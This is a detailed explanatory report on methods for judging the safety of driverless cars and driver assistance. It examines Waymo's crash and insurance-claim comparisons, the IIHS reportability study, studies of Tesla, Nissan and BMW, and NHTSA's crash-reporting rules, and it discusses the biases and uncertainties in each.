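The headline figures don't show how many cases are unknown, but a reader can calculate how many more serious crashes would change the result. Ten more would lower the reduction to 78 percent. It would take about 41 more before the interval included no difference from human drivers.

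Delays in obtaining police reports could matter because so much of the mileage is new. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so 37 percent of the June 2026 total came from the first half of 2026. Those miles are counted immediately, but a serious crash may not be counted until its police report is obtained. A cautious reader could exclude those miles but keep all three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 36 serious crashes over the remaining 170.7 million miles, so Waymo's reduction would be 92 percent.

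Two of the three crashes were probably fatal, whereas only about one in twelve crashes in this category would be fatal for human drivers. Waymo's city percentages imply that one crash was in the Phoenix area and two were in San Francisco, so the fatal crashes in Tempe and San Francisco described earlier are probably among them. The high share of deaths could be bad luck, but it could also result from non-fatal crashes missing from the data.

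### How much the adjustments matter

Both of Waymo's main adjustments raise the human crash rate and so make its own record look better. A sceptic might suspect that they create the result. Removing them shows how much they contribute to the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes:

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes expected | Waymo's 183 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| With both adjustments, as published | 1,024 | 82 percent fewer |
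| Without reweighting toward Waymo's streets | 794 | 77 percent fewer |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74 percent fewer |
| Without either | 540 | 66 percent fewer |

The rows without reweighting are approximate because they use the 29 percent effect from 2024, and Waymo has since expanded. Reweighting is hard to object to, since it would be plainly wrong to compare a taxi in the centre of a city with drivers in its suburbs. The correction for unreported crashes is more debatable. But even without that correction, which means assuming that people report every injury crash to the police, Waymo had about three-quarters fewer crashes than expected.

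The result is less reliable for very minor collisions. In 41 percent of the vehicle crashes that Waymo reported to the regulator, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Nobody knows how often human drivers have collisions this minor. Waymo says the benchmark for crashes with any property damage is the least trustworthy one available, and has stopped publishing a comparison with it.

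### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that human drivers didn't report. *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), instead removes the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, often because two companies reported the same crash, and removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not real crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.

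The three researchers read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on it. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they judged that a report was unlikely. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

Of the 736 crashes, 159 (22 percent) were classed as reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of the 159, and in 64 of those 89 the Waymo car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of roughly 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of about 4 per million over 222 billion miles, so Waymo's driverless rate was 68 percent lower. If the human rate is treated as exact, a count of 64 crashes gives an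 interval of about 59 to 75 percent for that reduction.

These judgements are subjective, and the researchers knew that every description involved an automated car. But only very large errors would cancel the result. Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate, 136 more than the researchers counted. They had classed roughly 300 other driverless Waymo crashes as unreportable, so they would have to be wrong about almost half of them.

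The two studies correct the mismatch in reporting from opposite sides but find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 81 percent in the IIHS study and 82 percent in Waymo's. This makes it less likely that either correction produced the result. Errors in the crash reports or mileage could still have affected both results, because both studies took these data from Waymo.

Neither study supports a claim about driverless cars in general. Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, had 50 reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because it lacked Cruise's driverless mileage. The researchers judged 35 percent of Cruise's crashes reportable, compared with 18 or 19 percent for other companies. That doesn't prove Cruise was more dangerous per mile, because a company with few trivial crashes can also have a high share of reportable ones.

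Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable. Three people could read several hundred incident descriptions, but the number of incidents will keep increasing as the fleets grow.

### Why San Francisco is 35 percent in one study and 90 in the other

The studies agree overall but differ on individual cities. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent below it in Los Angeles, and 35 percent below it in San Francisco, but 4 percent above it in Austin. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84 percent fewer in Austin.

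Waymo had only begun limited driverless operation in Austin in 2024, and IIHS had few crashes to count there. With three crashes, for example, the confidence interval would run from about 79 percent fewer crashes than human drivers to three times as many. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, enough for a much more precise estimate.

In San Francisco, the 35 percent covers all crashes that someone would report to the police, including those with only property damage, while the 90 percent covers injuries. Kusano and colleagues found that police records in California systematically miss crashes without injuries. If a driver in San Francisco dents another car and the police take no report, that crash is missing from the human total. The IIHS researchers might still count an identical crash by a Waymo because they thought a reasonable person would have reported it, which makes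 Waymo look worse than it is.

Poor records across California can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo did well in Los Angeles. Either San Francisco's police record even fewer minor crashes than those in Los Angeles, or something else is lowering the city's figure.

One possible explanation is the area IIHS chose for its human benchmark. It used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and many suburbs, and did not give more weight to the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's benchmark uses the counties it serves and gives more weight to the busiest districts. This gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix.

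Waymo's injury crash rate differs much less between these cities than the human rate does, at 0.67, 0.86 and 0.56. Its 90 percent reduction in San Francisco therefore comes mainly from the high human rate there. If human drivers in San Francisco crashed as rarely as those in Los Angeles, Waymo's reduction would be 73 percent at the same Waymo crash rate.

The studies also cover different years. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, the last year of the IIHS study, and its Bay Area total reached 82.4 million by June 2026. Most of the driving behind the 90 percent figure therefore happened after the IIHS study ended, with newer software and a larger service area. IIHS compared Waymo's crashes with human crashes from the same years, while Waymo still used a human benchmark from 2022 in the data files it released in 2025.

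Waymo's adjustments account for only a small part of the gap. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its 90 percent reduction would be 85 percent. Also removing the reweighting, assuming its average effect of 29 percent, would bring the reduction to about 81 percent. The rest of the gap, from 81 to 35 percent, must come from differences in the type of crash, the years covered and the wider area. The type of crash probably matters most, because even across all four cities IIHS found a smaller reduction for reportable crashes (68 percent) than for injuries (81 percent).

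Waymo's figure is more relevant for injuries in San Francisco, though it depends heavily on the benchmark. The 35 percent figure is a poor measure of Waymo's minor crashes without a better count of minor crashes by human drivers.

### Who did the research, and by what rules

Waymo's employees wrote the study of 56.7 million miles, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Waymo replies that journals reviewed the methods and that anyone can download the data. Outsiders do check the data, and in 2024 Lee and Hesse prompted a correction to Waymo's original definition, which had favoured its own cars.

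Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) presents the IIHS study as independent and as some of the strongest evidence so far. IIHS did the analysis independently, but the data came from Waymo. NHTSA can investigate if it suspects gaps in the crash reports, but Waymo provides its mileage figures voluntarily. Exaggerated mileage alone could explain the 82 percent reduction only if Waymo had claimed more than five times the miles it drove. That is hard to believe of a public taxi service, though an audit would be better evidence.

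Researchers from Waymo and IIHS also helped write the rules by which others judge such studies. Both took part in the working group that met in Washington in January 2024 and produced the RAVE checklist. The name stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, meaning an evaluation of crashes that have already happened. Its fifteen recommendations fall into three groups of five:

- **Quality:** match the crash and mileage data on both sides, make cautious choices, prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly, justify any adjustments, and calculate the uncertainty.
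- **Transparency:** name the data sources, summarize both datasets, describe the fleet, explain the method well enough for others to repeat it, and state the limitations.
- **Interpretation:** consider earlier research, ask a specific question, draw only conclusions that the design supports, take care when applying results for minor crashes to severe ones, and give crashes per mile instead of miles per crash.

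Each recommendation includes more detailed items, which the checklist marks as required or recommended. For example, a study must address differences in how the two sides report crashes and must use the same units for both. Tesla's comparison of its airbag crashes with the nation's tow-away crashes would fail the first requirement, although the checklist is meant for driverless systems.

When researchers can't remove a bias, Scanlon and colleagues advise them either to show how the result changes under different assumptions or to choose the assumption that makes the automated system look less safe. IIHS took the second approach when it counted doubtful crashes as reportable. Waymo's headline injury figure uses a benchmark corrected for unreported crashes, so it isn't the most cautious comparison. Waymo also offers the uncorrected comparison, which gives a lower figure, as a download.

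Some of the checklist's optional items seem too important to be optional. It requires researchers to match crash reporting but only recommends that they match driving conditions, which were a large part of the problem with Tesla's averages. It also only recommends that conclusions stay within what the study design allows. None of the fifteen recommendations calls for independent authors or audited mileage, so a company could follow all of them and still be the only source for the most important figures.

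### Which people, cars and roads

Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average driver instead of a sober, attentive one. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. Calculating a crash rate for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which public records don't show. In simulations, the company does use a stricter benchmark, a modeled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard.

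A rough calculation shows how much the objection could matter. If drunk, tired and distracted drivers had 30 percent of human injury crashes but drove hardly any miles, leaving them out would reduce the expected number from 1,024 to 717, and Waymo would still have 74 percent fewer. In reality these drivers cover more miles than that, so removing the same crashes would have a smaller effect. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if careful drivers had a crash rate 82 percent below the average. That would be difficult even for an excellent driver, because other people would still run into them.

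Professional drivers may be a better comparison than drivers in general, since many passengers who choose a Waymo would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and miles for these drivers across the range of outcomes the company studies. Professionals have more practice, but they may also work long hours and look at an app while driving, so it isn't clear whether using them would raise or lower the benchmark crash rate.

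Waymo's cars, like Tesla's, are also newer than the average car. The police records behind the benchmark don't separate miles by the age of the car. An insurance study, described in the next chapter, did compare Waymo's cars with recent models and found that their advantage was only slightly smaller.

These objections could all be partly right at once. A reader could reject both of Waymo's adjustments, remove 30 percent of the remaining expected crashes to account for impaired and distracted drivers, and remove another 15 percent for older cars. That would leave 321 expected injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would still be 43 percent fewer. This combination is deliberately harsh, because there is no good reason to give up the reweighting.

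Freeway miles may also make Waymo's reduction in crashes look slightly larger than it is. The human benchmark covers surface streets, but Waymo appears to apply it to all 271.3 million of its miles, since multiplying the two gives the company's expected number of crashes. Any freeway miles in that total inflate the expected number, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and people crashed half as often there, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 81 percent.

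The data provide almost no evidence of how safely Waymo drives on freeways. Crashes at freeway speeds are more severe, and the company's large advantage at intersections would not help there. Waymo says it will publish separate freeway results once it has enough miles for a comparison.

### Harms that crash rates leave out

Crashes per mile also don't show whether a service adds miles to the road. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. If a Waymo trip required 15 percent more driving than the same trip with a human driver, the reduction in injury crashes per trip would be 79 percent instead of 82 percent.

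The difference would be larger for someone who would otherwise have driven their own car, which rarely travels empty. If Waymo's cars drove half their miles without passengers, they would have 64 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers per mile of passenger travel.

Waymo argues that total crashes could rise only if its service increased overall driving by more than 80 percent, which understates its case. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive more than five times the miles they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. The extra traffic would be a nuisance long before then, which is a large part of Streetsblog SF's complaint.

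The same article lists harms that may never produce a crash report, such as driverless cars parking in bike lanes, passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles. A patient can die because a car blocked an ambulance, even if there was no collision. Human drivers do all of these things too, but nobody counts how often per million miles, so researchers can't build a human benchmark for these harms as they do for crashes.

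Streetsblog SF also considers human drivers far too low a standard and would rather see the money go to public transport, which is much safer than cars. Waymo's results compare its cars only with other cars, so they do not contradict this view. A city choosing between funding buses and making room for more driverless taxis would need to compare injuries per passenger trip for both.

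## Insurance claims and studies that use crashes alone

Comparisons of Waymo with human drivers have two weak points. Police records miss many human crashes, and the mileage of the driverless cars comes from the company. Insurance claims help fill the gaps in police records, because people can claim for a crash that the police never recorded. Studies that compare crashes only with other crashes don't need the company's mileage figures.

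Waymo's cars had about 90 percent fewer insurance claims than human drivers, a larger reduction than crash reports showed. Insurers who studied driver assistance found no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking already prevents. Studies that use crashes alone can show where a system does relatively badly, but not whether it crashes more or less often than people do.

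### What a claim measures

If a driver backs into a neighbour's car, the neighbour can claim under the driver's property damage liability insurance, and the driver can claim for their own car under collision coverage. If the neighbour was hurt, there may also be a bodily injury liability claim. Liability insurance pays only when the insured driver was at fault, so a driver who is rear-ended at a red light adds nothing to their own liability claim figures.

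The rate of liability claims is therefore a rough measure of how often drivers are at fault for harming other people, but it can miss crashes that a driver provokes. If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the insurers will usually blame the driver behind. A fleet that often braked this way could be hazardous and still have very few liability claims.

The number of claims also depends on how willing people are to file them. Someone with a scratched door may accept cash from another driver or let the matter go, but may be quicker to claim against a large company, which would make a driverless fleet look worse. However, the fleet's cameras record every crash, and the video may discourage weak claims. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

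Insurers' main advantage is how much they know about cars and drivers. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, collects data from companies that insure about 85 percent of private cars in the United States. Its records include the ZIP code where each car is kept and the age and sex of the main driver on the policy (HLDI, 2019). Carmakers add lists of which individual cars have which features. Analysts can then compare cars with and without a feature when the cars are the same model and year, are kept in similarly crowded places, and have similar drivers.

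Insurers know much less about the crash itself. Their claims data don't show the type of road or whether the driver had the feature on. HLDI also usually measures exposure in insured vehicle years, so two cars each insured for six months together count as one year, however far they were driven. If a feature led people to drive more, it would look less safe than it was per mile.

### Waymo's liability claims

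Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property damage claims for human drivers. Waymo's rate works out to three claims in total.

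The second study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) reported 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, and the reported reductions imply that human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25 over the same distance. If those human figures are exact, the 95 percent intervals run from 77 to 95 percent fewer property damage claims and from 71 to 99 percent fewer bodily injury claims.

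Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and Swiss Re supplied the human benchmark, drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. The two companies were not independent of each other in this work, since Waymo employees were among the researchers on the first study. But a liability claim starts with someone outside the company who wants money from it, and who therefore has good reason to make sure Waymo doesn't overlook the claim.

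The study also compares Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models that have modern driver assistance and crash avoidance features, to check whether newer cars explain Waymo's advantage. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims. These percentages imply that the recent models had only about 14 and 20 percent fewer claims, respectively, than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

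*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study's human mileage may be inaccurate because it was based on estimates of how far insured people drive in a year. Such an error could change the result by some percentage points but could hardly eliminate it. Human drivers would have to have driven about eight times as far as Swiss Re estimated to match Waymo's rate of property damage claims per mile.

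The benchmark also matches location imperfectly, because insurers classify a car by where its owner keeps it. A car kept in central San Francisco may do much of its driving on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile. If so, the human claim rate is too low for the city streets where Waymo mostly drove, and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

Late claims could bias the result in Waymo's favour. Injury claims can take a long time to appear and settle, and a fast-growing fleet has driven many of its miles recently. A fair comparison has to allow both sides the same time for claims to arrive.

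Eleven claims are also too few to divide between four cities or several versions of the software. Insurers' standard method for handling this problem is credibility weighting, which combines a group's own record with the average for similar groups. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a version of it to 648 Waymo crashes. Even with that many crashes, each city's own record received a weight of only 12 to 46 percent.

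### Claims before and after Autopilot

HLDI also used claims to study whether Autopilot made Teslas safer. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes two comparisons of claims for the Model S.

One Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) study compared Teslas that had the sensors for Autopilot with older Teslas that didn't. The newer cars had 11 percent fewer property damage liability claims and 21 percent fewer bodily injury liability claims, but 29 to 39 percent more claims under two types of insurance that cover injuries to people inside the insured car. HLDI could not explain the increase. The comparison is weak evidence about Autopilot because the same sensors also support automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warning.

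The other analysis compared claims for cars with the sensors before and after October 2015, when Tesla activated Autopilot. Collision claims fell by 13 percent. HLDI found no significant change in either type of liability claim or in either type of claim for injuries inside the car.

This design avoids two of the faults in NHTSA's study. An insurer knows when each policy began and ended, so the exposure data has no gaps like those in Tesla's odometer readings. The "before" period also includes cars wrecked before Autopilot arrived, which NHTSA left out.

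HLDI's "before" period lasted only nine months, and the comparison had no control group. HLDI couldn't tell which owners had bought Autopilot, so the "after" period includes cars without it, which would dilute any effect. The software released that October also included automatic parking, which could have reduced collision claims by preventing scrapes against posts and walls, without changing how safely the cars drove on highways. HLDI had no way to separate the effect of automatic parking from that of safer highway driving.

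### Nissan, BMW and the headlights

Nissan's ProPILOT Assist combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) gave the first results. After adjustment for other safety features, Nissan Rogues with the system had 12 percent fewer property damage liability claims and 43 percent fewer bodily injury liability claims than comparable Rogues without it.

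Neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant result among the five types of claim was a 28 percent fall in claims under no-fault injury insurance. Cars with ProPILOT Assist made up only 2 percent of the 462,000 insured vehicle years in the study, or about 9,000. When HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021 with another model year, the apparent benefit disappeared. Forward collision warning and automatic braking still reduced property damage liability claims by 8 percent, but ProPILOT Assist produced no measurable further reduction.

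HLDI found a similar pattern for BMW and Mini cars. Those with collision warning and automatic braking had 13 percent fewer property damage liability claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. Adding BMW's lane-centring system brought no further reduction. The benefit of adaptive cruise control is uncertain because those cars also had better automatic braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds.

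A real benefit on highways could easily go unnoticed in claims data. In 2021, interstates carried 26 percent of US miles but had 10 percent of crashes. If drivers used a system for half of their interstate driving, and it prevented half the crashes they would otherwise have had during that driving, their total crashes would fall by about 2.5 percent. HLDI could not detect an effect that small in its data. Even for automatic braking, which far more of the cars had, its 2019 interval ran from 3 to 14 percent fewer property damage liability claims.

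Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore studied the same Nissan and BMW models using police reports from 17 states, which record the road and the type of crash. She estimated mileage from odometer readings taken at inspections, services and sales, rather than from carmakers' data. She looked only at crashes that the systems might prevent, on the highways they were designed for.

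The results at first seemed to favour ProPILOT Assist. On these highways, Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking ran into the car ahead 49 percent less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54 percent when the car also had adaptive cruise control, and 62 percent with ProPILOT Assist. Lane departure crashes were 44 percent less common with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention.

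Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where people seldom use such systems. The apparent benefit was just as large there, so something else about the cars or their drivers probably produced it.

IIHS (2024) suggests that headlights explain the differences in crash rates. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a more expensive package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. The differences were also largest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departure crashes on either kind of road.

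David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That fairly describes what these studies found, but the cars were five to eleven years old at the time. The studies are weak evidence about newer systems such as Tesla's FSD, which people also use on city streets. The test on slow roads would still be useful for any system that drivers mostly use on highways.

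### Counting the cars that were hit

Some researchers have only crash records, without data on insured years or miles. They can still estimate exposure using a method called quasi-induced exposure, which treats the not-at-fault cars in crashes as a sample of the cars on the road. Drivers who run into the car ahead don't choose which car to hit, so a type of car that makes up a fifth of traffic should make up about a fifth of the cars hit from behind.

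Suppose that the police recorded 900 rear-end crashes on a highway, each involving two cars:

| | Hit from behind | Ran into the car ahead | Times at fault for each time hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with automatic braking | 180 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Cars without it | 720 | 800 | 1.11 |

Cars with automatic braking were a fifth of the cars that were hit, so they were probably about a fifth of the traffic. But they were only a ninth of the cars that ran into others, which is 0.56 times their estimated share of traffic. For cars without automatic braking, the same figure is 1.11. Dividing 0.56 by 1.11 gives a rate ratio of 0.5, so automatic braking appears to halve the rate at which cars run into the one ahead.

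Davis, Stern and colleagues used this method in *Estimating the Safety Effects of Automated Vehicle Technologies* to study rear-end crashes on interstates around Minneapolis and St Paul in 2020. They estimated a rate ratio of 0.196, or about 80 percent fewer such crashes with automatic braking. Earlier studies using the same method found reductions of 34 to 49 percent. Davis and colleagues had to infer from incomplete records which cars had the feature, and they were trying to repeat the result with data from other years.

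The method fails if a feature changes how often a car is hit. If cars with automatic braking stop more suddenly, other drivers may run into them more often. Estimating traffic from the cars that are hit would then overstate the share of cars with automatic braking and understate the rate at which they run into others.

### Matched crashes and the danger at dusk

Medical researchers often use matched case-control studies to study rare diseases. For smoking and lung cancer, they might compare lung cancer patients with similar people who don't have the disease, and ask how many in each group smoked. The second group is essential because it shows how common smoking is among people without lung cancer.

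*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) adapted this design to cars. Its cases were 548 California crashes involving cars with automated driving systems. It matched each one with five crashes of human-driven cars at or near the same place, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day.

They then compared the odds that a crash had a particular feature. Crashes of automated cars had 5.25 times the odds of happening at dawn or dusk, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 10.8, and twice the odds of happening during a turn. They had 0.46 times the odds of being rear-end crashes, 0.17 times the odds of being crashes in which one car hit the side of another, and 0.02 times the odds of involving a car running off the road.

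Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated systems are generally safer than human drivers except at dawn, at dusk and in turns. Their design can't support this, because the control group also consists of crashes. Nothing in the data shows how much driving either group did without crashing. The following invented examples all give an odds ratio of 5 for dawn and dusk:

| Driver, over the same distance | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Crashes at other times | Odds ratio for dawn or dusk |
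|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5 | 95 | |
| System A | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| System B | 25 | 95 | 5 |
| System C | 50 | 190 | 5 |

System A is as safe as people at dusk and much safer the rest of the time. System B is more dangerous only at dusk, and System C is more dangerous all the time. An odds ratio of 5 is a reason for engineers to examine how a system performs in low light, but a passenger could not use it to decide whether to ride at sunset.

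The dusk result has other problems. Only 3.5 percent of crashes involving automated or driver-assisted cars in the full dataset happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 percent of crashes involving human-driven cars. If the share was similar among the 548 matched crashes, the finding is based on about 19 crashes. Matching by time of day also removes most of the variation in light, since two crashes at the same place and hour usually happen in similar light. The remaining variation may reflect the season or differences in how companies and police officers fill in their forms.

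Some of the automated cars' crashes may not reflect the software. When one of these cars rear-ended a human-driven car in the wider dataset, a person was driving the automated car 72 percent of the time. Companies also had to report many more minor collisions than the police record. That alone would make serious crashes, such as running off the road, a smaller share of the automated cars' total.

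### The mix of crashes across all operators

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) deals with the reporting problem more carefully. The study covers every company that reports automated-vehicle crashes under the federal Standing General Order, including those that don't publish their mileage. Jang combined 3,773 reports into 2,450 separate incidents and compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers.

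A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the companies' written crash descriptions into the crash types used in the national sample. Jang then kept only the more serious crashes, using several definitions of serious. One required an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and another covered crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang counted a difference as a finding only if it appeared under every definition.

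Two differences between driverless cars and human drivers passed this test. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. Where Jang could check the model's coding against other fields in the reports, the model had put too many of the automated cars' crashes in this category, so correcting the errors would strengthen the finding. The coding of turns across another car's path can't be checked directly against the federal reports. As a rough substitute, Jang counted every crash with a recorded left turn or U-turn. These were still a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers in the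 simpler comparisons, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive.

This does not necessarily contradict the doubled odds for turning in Abdel-Aty and Ding's study, because the two categories differ. A car hit from behind while waiting to turn left was turning but had not crossed anyone's path. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that automated cars may hesitate in turns and get hit as a result.

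Jang also applied quasi-induced exposure to the more serious rear-end crashes. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them, with an interval from 5 to 23. For human drivers the number is 100, because every rear-end crash between two human-driven cars has one striking car and one struck car. This ratio doesn't measure how often either kind of crash happens, since the same crashes would produce the same ratio whether the cars had driven 1 million miles or 100 million.

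Covering every operator also has limited benefit because Waymo accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison. Without Waymo, the rear-end figure is 14 per 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45.

The study also shows that crash records can mislead. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, largely because companies tow cars that can't continue driving themselves. If every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appear to make up about ten times as large a share of the driverless record as of the human one. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no reversing crashes remain.

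Empty cars cause a similar problem. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious crashes of driverless cars and 66 percent of those of human-driven cars. But about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside. When they had passengers, someone was hurt in 44 percent of the crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the gap.

### Where the methods agree

All three kinds of evidence suggest that Waymo's cars rarely cause crashes. The 88 to 92 percent reduction in liability claims is somewhat larger than the 82 percent reduction in all injury crashes. If the software mostly prevents crashes that the car itself would cause, the reduction should be larger for liability claims, because they leave out crashes that other drivers cause.

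The rear-end results agree closely. IIHS, using mileage, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. Dividing the remaining 9 percent by the remaining 60 percent gives 0.15, or 15 crashes caused for every 100 suffered. Jang's estimate, which uses no mileage, is 12, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The IIHS figures also contradict the assumption in quasi-induced exposure that cars are hit in proportion to their mileage, but the resulting error is small here and makes Waymo look worse.

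Single-vehicle crashes show the same pattern. In Waymo's mileage-based figures, its rate of these crashes was 97 percent below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes overall was 82 percent below. Single-vehicle crashes should therefore make up about a sixth as large a share of Waymo's injury crashes as of human drivers'. Jang's estimates of this ratio, which use different years and definitions, range from about a fifth to just over a half. These comparisons are not fully independent, because they use many of the same federal crash reports. The insurance claims are a separate record, though Waymo supplied those too.

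For driver assistance, insurance claims and police reports both show that automatic emergency braking works. It reduces property damage liability claims by 8 to 13 percent and the rear-end crashes it is meant to prevent by about half. The reduction in claims is smaller, as expected, because claims cover every kind of crash. Neither source shows a further benefit that researchers can confidently attribute to automated steering. According to Cicchino, a separate comparison of General Motors cars with and without the Super Cruise system also found no meaningful difference on highways.

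## Incident reports and investigations

Many of the studies above used the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. The agency collects these reports to find defects, and counting the reports is a poor way to rank companies. But one well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible, reveal its cause and justify a recall, even when nobody knows how often the failure happens.

### What companies must report

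The Standing General Order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it, about a hundred of them. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, is stricter for automated driving than for driver assistance:

| Deadline | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
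|---|---|---|
| Five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle was towed |
| Middle of the next month | Nothing further | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit something |

The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears only through a news story or a lawsuit. The company has to report the crash even if it has not checked the account.

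The $1,000 threshold, new in 2025, removed many small crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car, often while the automated car was stopped. Reports from before and after June 2025 therefore cover different kinds of crash, and a company's count could fall after that date even if its cars drove the same way as before. The revision also ended most double reporting, in which two companies had to report the same crash.

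In May 2026 NHTSA applied to extend the reporting program for three years without changing its requirements. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will send about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, and mentions a plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Why the counts do not rank companies

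In the same document, NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Some commenters on the extension wanted companies to report their mileage too. The agency refused because this would change the order's focus and add to the companies' work, and because it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

Reporting mileage would add little work for driverless fleets, which already record their miles. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report automated-driving crashes and estimates two hours for each report. If each company also spent two hours a month reporting its mileage, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 percent of the hours the agency estimates for the whole order.

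Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Consumer Reports (2026) cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted the company. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars and hears of 90, while the other relies on customers and hears of 30. The second carmaker would seem three times safer only because it heard about fewer of its crashes.

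*Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's guide to the data, gives a similar warning. Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its cars to look for crashes, but NHTSA kept the existing rule.

Duplicate reports also inflate the counts. Of the 3,773 automated-driving reports Jang collected, 437 were earlier versions of reports that companies later updated. After removing these and out-of-scope reports, Jang had 3,031 reports of 2,668 crashes. The extra reports often came from two companies reporting the same crash, either Cruise and its owner General Motors or Waymo and its contractor Transdev.

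The form has no standard entry for a driverless car. Waymo gives the type of driver as "none", while Cruise gave it as "remote". Someone who searched the 2021 to 2024 crashes in Jang's comparison for "none" would find 456, 455 of them Waymo's, and might conclude that Cruise had hardly operated without drivers.

Companies that test automated cars on California's public roads have had to report how often disengagements occur, meaning the software gives up control or the test driver takes over. These reports include mileage but don't count crashes. Lin and colleagues note that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) presents them as records of each company's testing, not as comparisons between companies.

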